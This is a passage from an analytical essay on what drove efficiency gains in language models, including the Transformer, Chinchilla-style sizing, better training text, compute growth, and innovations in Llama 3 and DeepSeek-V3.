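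The same thing happened within the Transformer family. When the researchers put back four older components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the components' separate effects predicts 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts no longer suit it. If so, testing parts one by one would exaggerate each one's contribution. The size of the overlap is uncertain, since another analysis of the same training runs gives 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9.

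Such overlap would reduce the combined gain implied by Altman's claim that hundreds of small wins had a "multiplicative impact". Suppose OpenAI made 100 improvements and measured each one separately as a 3 percent gain. If the gains multiply, their combined effect equals using about 19 times as much compute (1.03^100 ≈ 19.2). If they overlap as much as the changes between the LSTM and the modern Transformer did, it equals about 7 times as much. With the much greater overlap among the four Transformer components, it would equal only about twice as much.

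Altman could still be right that the gains multiply. If a lab tests each improvement on top of all the earlier ones, any overlap reduces the measured gain of the later ones, so the measured gains multiply by definition. The experiment gives reason to be cautious about adding up results from separate papers, because each team has chosen its own baseline. Altman didn't say how OpenAI measured its small wins.

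### Gains that grow with compute

A total gain of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues added rough estimates from other papers for mixture of experts, better text and better ways of dividing text into tokens, and still got less than 100. They suspected that the missing gains appear only in large training runs, so they trained Transformers and LSTMs in a range of small sizes and compared their scaling laws. Above an irreducible loss of 1.9, the fits were

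Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. For every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, the LSTM's compute must increase about 24-fold to match its loss (the ratio of their scaling exponents, 0.093 / 0.067, is 1.39, and 10 to the power of 1.39 is about 24). The Transformer's compute advantage thus grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase. In the experiments, this advantage rose from about 8 times to 29 times. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and several hundred times at 2023 levels.

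The four older components hardly changed the exponent. A Transformer with all of them had an exponent of −0.089 instead of −0.093, which would add a factor of only about 1.7 over a 100,000-fold increase in compute. These small improvements are therefore worth about as much in a cheap experiment as in an expensive training run, which makes them easier to find.

The other large gain came from Chinchilla's rule for balancing parameters and text. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that developers had followed the earlier advice from Kaplan's team, then used DeepMind's loss formula to calculate how much compute that wasted. The waste grows from a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023.

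The paper's estimate for the whole period is a gain of about 3,360 times. The table divides it up by doublings, with rounded figures.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

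Two changes thus account for 88 percent of the estimated gain, making it much more concentrated than Altman's hundreds of wins or Hanson's thousands of small insights.

The main weakness of this estimate is extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP and the figures for 2023 extend the curves across about five powers of ten. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger, and the curves still agree with the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes account for most of the doublings throughout that range, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more reliable than the total. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar work on LSTMs might narrow the gap.

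The paper may understate the gain from mixture of experts, which it counts as a constant factor of 2 within "everything else". Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates differ a good deal, with one giving a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. If the factor were 7 instead of 2, the total gain would be nearly 12,000, and mixture of experts would account for about a fifth of the doublings, so there would be three large changes instead of two.

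A scale-dependent innovation can also make progress in methods look steady when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose developers train the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute. Its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM rises every year, but it has no gain from better methods over the previous year's Transformer. Forethought, apparently using an earlier version of the Gundlach paper that ran to 2025, gives a total gain of 21,400 times with the historical growth in compute, but only 155 times if every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

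### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The switch to the Transformer can't explain why GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, because both are Transformers. The architecture made GPT-4's enormous training run worthwhile, which explains why scale helped but doesn't add another difference between the two models. The balance between parameters and training text is a better candidate, since DeepMind published its finding on that balance a year before GPT-4's release.

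According to the paper's formula, following Kaplan's rule exactly at GPT-3's level of compute would reduce compute efficiency by a factor of about 11. But the rule called for a model with just over 500 billion parameters, and OpenAI had stopped at 175 billion. For GPT-3's actual size and amount of text, the formula gives a factor of only about 3. Ho and colleagues had similarly estimated that the new rule reduced the compute large models needed by a factor of 2 to 4.

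A threefold gain from the better balance would be large for a single idea, but OpenAI used more than 60 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. Compute would have contributed about six doublings and the better balance about one and a half. This estimate assumes that OpenAI adopted the new balance, which it never confirmed, and it leaves out gains from better training text.

### Better training text

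Gundlach and colleagues used the same collection of web pages throughout, so their experiments could not detect gains from better text. In September 2026, two other researchers published an experiment that compared text and model design directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, including its architecture, optimizer and settings, and a public collection of training text. They combined recipes and texts to train small models, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

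Switching from 2019 training text to 2025 training text was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the 2019 training recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times. The 2019 text contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from a much larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

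These two gains don't multiply either. Their product is 44, but the newest recipe and the newest text together improved efficiency by 57 percent a year, or about 15 times over six years, which isn't much more than the gain from text alone.

The result depends on the choice of tests. Most were multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and everyday reasoning, which a filter that favours educational pages would especially help with. A varied collection that included medical papers, legal opinions and computer code did worse than the simpler collection from 2019, perhaps because the tests covered little of what it added. The varied collection might have done better than the simpler one on a benchmark of programming problems. Some of the gain from better text may therefore be closer to test practice than to general improvement, much like the soft contamination that Spiesberger and colleagues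 studied.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to large models. Poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, but a large model may be able to absorb almost everything. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering becomes less useful as compute grows and eventually does harm.

The choice of text also seems to matter in much larger training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports results from the chip company Nvidia for models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. Each run took almost 5,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in the experiment with yearly recipes. The average score on ten tests was 60.1 percent with one collection of web text and 53.2 percent with another, a larger difference than the gain from the paper's new architecture. However, Nvidia had made the higher-scoring collection, so it had an interest in the result.

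The paper suggests that one reason for the difference was that Nvidia had used a language model to rewrite much of its text. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, a model often could not answer a question about a fact after reading it 100 times in the same words, but could after reading it in varied wordings. Rewriting can therefore help a developer get more from the same information, which makes better data harder to distinguish from better methods.

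Epoch AI also thinks that text accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. It compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. If methods had improved tenfold each year, as Ho guesses they do now, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs look too similar to explain such a difference. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts and different versions of attention and position encoding, but is still recognisably the same kind of network.

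Part of the rest may come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance for about 3 percent of its training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation is a better explanation for low-compute copies of existing abilities than for the first model to reach a new level. In March 2023, no public model was better than GPT-4, so OpenAI could not have distilled GPT-4 from one.

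### What explains the best models' scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, the release period and the developer, and treated the remainder as specific to the model.

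They measured scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. In their fit, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. This raises a score of 50 percent to 69 percent, but a score already near 100 percent rises much less.

For the best models, compute accounted for roughly 80 to 90 percent of performance. From Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023) to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (early 2025), the score rose by 2.5 log-odds. More compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the entire rise. Methods shared across the field added 0.7, and the switch from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3. Differences between the individual models subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's.

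This estimate has two serious problems. The comparison doesn't begin at the frontier, because GPT-4 was considerably better than Llama 2 and was already available when Meta released it. OpenAI also never published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the compute figure is an outsider's estimate. If that figure is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without models whose compute figures came from that source, and compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier.

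Away from the frontier, methods mattered far more. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 percent of the differences in scores. Small developers would have needed 61 times as much compute to match the results of the most efficient developer. Even among models from the same developer and period, an especially efficient one could match an inefficient one trained with 41 times as much compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a low but fixed score fell about fiftyfold. Small improvements and good data can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for an existing ability, even if scale accounts for most of the best models' lead.

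### Why the studies give different answers

The studies blame different causes largely because they start from different models and measure different things.

| Study | Starting point | Measure | Largest source of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Recurrent networks from 2012 | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | Compute |
| Gundlach and colleagues | An LSTM | Loss on one collection of web text | The Transformer |
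| Experiment with yearly recipes and text | GPT-2's recipe and text | Ten easy benchmarks | Better text |
| Mertens and colleagues | Llama 2, for the best models | MMLU-Pro | Compute |

An experiment that begins with GPT-2 can't measure the gain from the Transformer, because GPT-2 already was one, and an experiment that uses the same text throughout can't measure the gain from better text. The two experiments also tested how to get more from a given amount of compute, so neither could show that the growth of compute was the main cause of progress. Mertens and colleagues did include that growth, but in their analysis, the effect of better text is part of what they attribute to the developer, the period or the individual model.

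Estimates of the Transformer's value also differ because the studies used different assumptions. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7, whereas Gundlach and colleagues estimated 352. Ho and colleagues averaged over models of many sizes and assumed that methods improve steadily with time. Their time trend would therefore have included much of the advantage that the Transformer gained as training runs grew.

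The four results can all be correct. If they are, the Transformer made large amounts of compute much more useful, developers then spent far more on compute, and better training text improved the results they got from it. Many smaller changes also helped, but their combined effect on loss was modest.

The biggest omission from these studies is post-training. Human feedback made GPT-4 far easier to use, but that improvement would not show up in a study of loss and would hardly affect MMLU-Pro scores. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use when answering. When they included ten of them, frontier progress depended less on compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about post-training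 to work out a reliable trend.

Counting FLOP also misses the work that makes large training runs possible. A run on thousands of chips can fail because numbers grow out of control, memory runs out or the chips spend too long waiting for each other. A technique that prevents such failures may have a compute-equivalent gain of 1 in a small experiment and still be essential for a large run. Much of the engineering that Brockman and Altman described in 2023 was probably of this kind.

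*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, tries to combine these sources. It credits the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule with large gains, and estimates that all other changes to the learning method since 2018 were worth less than a factor of 10. It checks this against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times the $73 it cost to train nanochat. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips and 8 to better text. The author chose these numbers to fit the total and says they have never trained a language model, so the numbers show only that such a breakdown is plausible.

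### Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the "0 to 2 insights" forecast

The LessWrong reader who disputed Altman's account had predicted that a very simple system would soon match GPT-4's performance and compute efficiency, and that zero to two insights would separate that system from GPT-3. Two families of open models reached roughly GPT-4's level in 2024, and their developers described how they built them.

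Meta's Llama 3 is an ordinary Transformer that uses all its parameters for every token, and a programmer can write out the network in a few hundred lines of code. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the usual estimate for GPT-4. But a version with 70 billion parameters came close to the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks with about a third of GPT-4's estimated compute.

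DeepSeek-V3 was more efficient and more complicated. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek achieved this efficiency by combining a mixture of experts with a compressed form of attention, lower-precision arithmetic and several other techniques.

The forecast was therefore largely right that a simple design would be enough. Its estimate of the number of insights is harder to judge. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in the two families, 24 in Llama 3 and 17 in DeepSeek-V3, with five in both. The count shrinks quickly under stricter definitions of an insight.

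| What counts as an insight | Number in the two families |
|---|---|
| Every innovation in the catalogue | 36 |
| Only those that do more than speed up the same calculation | 23 |
| As above, with related entries merged and without the Transformer and the tokenization method that GPT-3 already used | 15 |
| Only those with evidence of a gain of 2 or more | About 2 |

Thirteen entries are faster ways to do mathematically equivalent work. Most of them divide a model or its training data among many chips. Another, FlashAttention, calculates ordinary attention with far less traffic between a chip and its memory. These techniques took ingenuity, and Meta could hardly have trained Llama 3 without some of them.

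Some of the other entries overlap. Three concern 8-bit arithmetic, two concern predicting several tokens at once, and two concern filling in the middle of a text. The two ideas left in the last row are the better balance between parameters and text and the mixture of experts. The last count is the least certain, because nobody has published a good large-scale estimate for several of the other ideas.

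We can therefore say that the reader's forecast came true if we count only large improvements, or that it failed badly if we count every technique the developers needed. Counting only large improvements suits the question of what makes the models better on paper. Counting every technique is closer to what Altman was describing, since a company has to get all of them working to train the model.

Under either definition, the catalogue supports Hanson's view of who makes the improvements. The improvements it lists date from 2014 to 2024 and come from companies and universities in at least seven countries. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 it used, and Barnett thinks that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

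Improvements to data are the hardest to count. Only four entries concern data and tokenization, although better text produced the largest gain in the experiment with recipes from 2019 to 2025. Llama 3 trained on about 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3. Meta had to find that text, remove duplicates and decide what to keep, and most such decisions are too small and specific to publish as new ideas. One could count all of this as a single insight, that better text matters, or as hundreds of small improvements.
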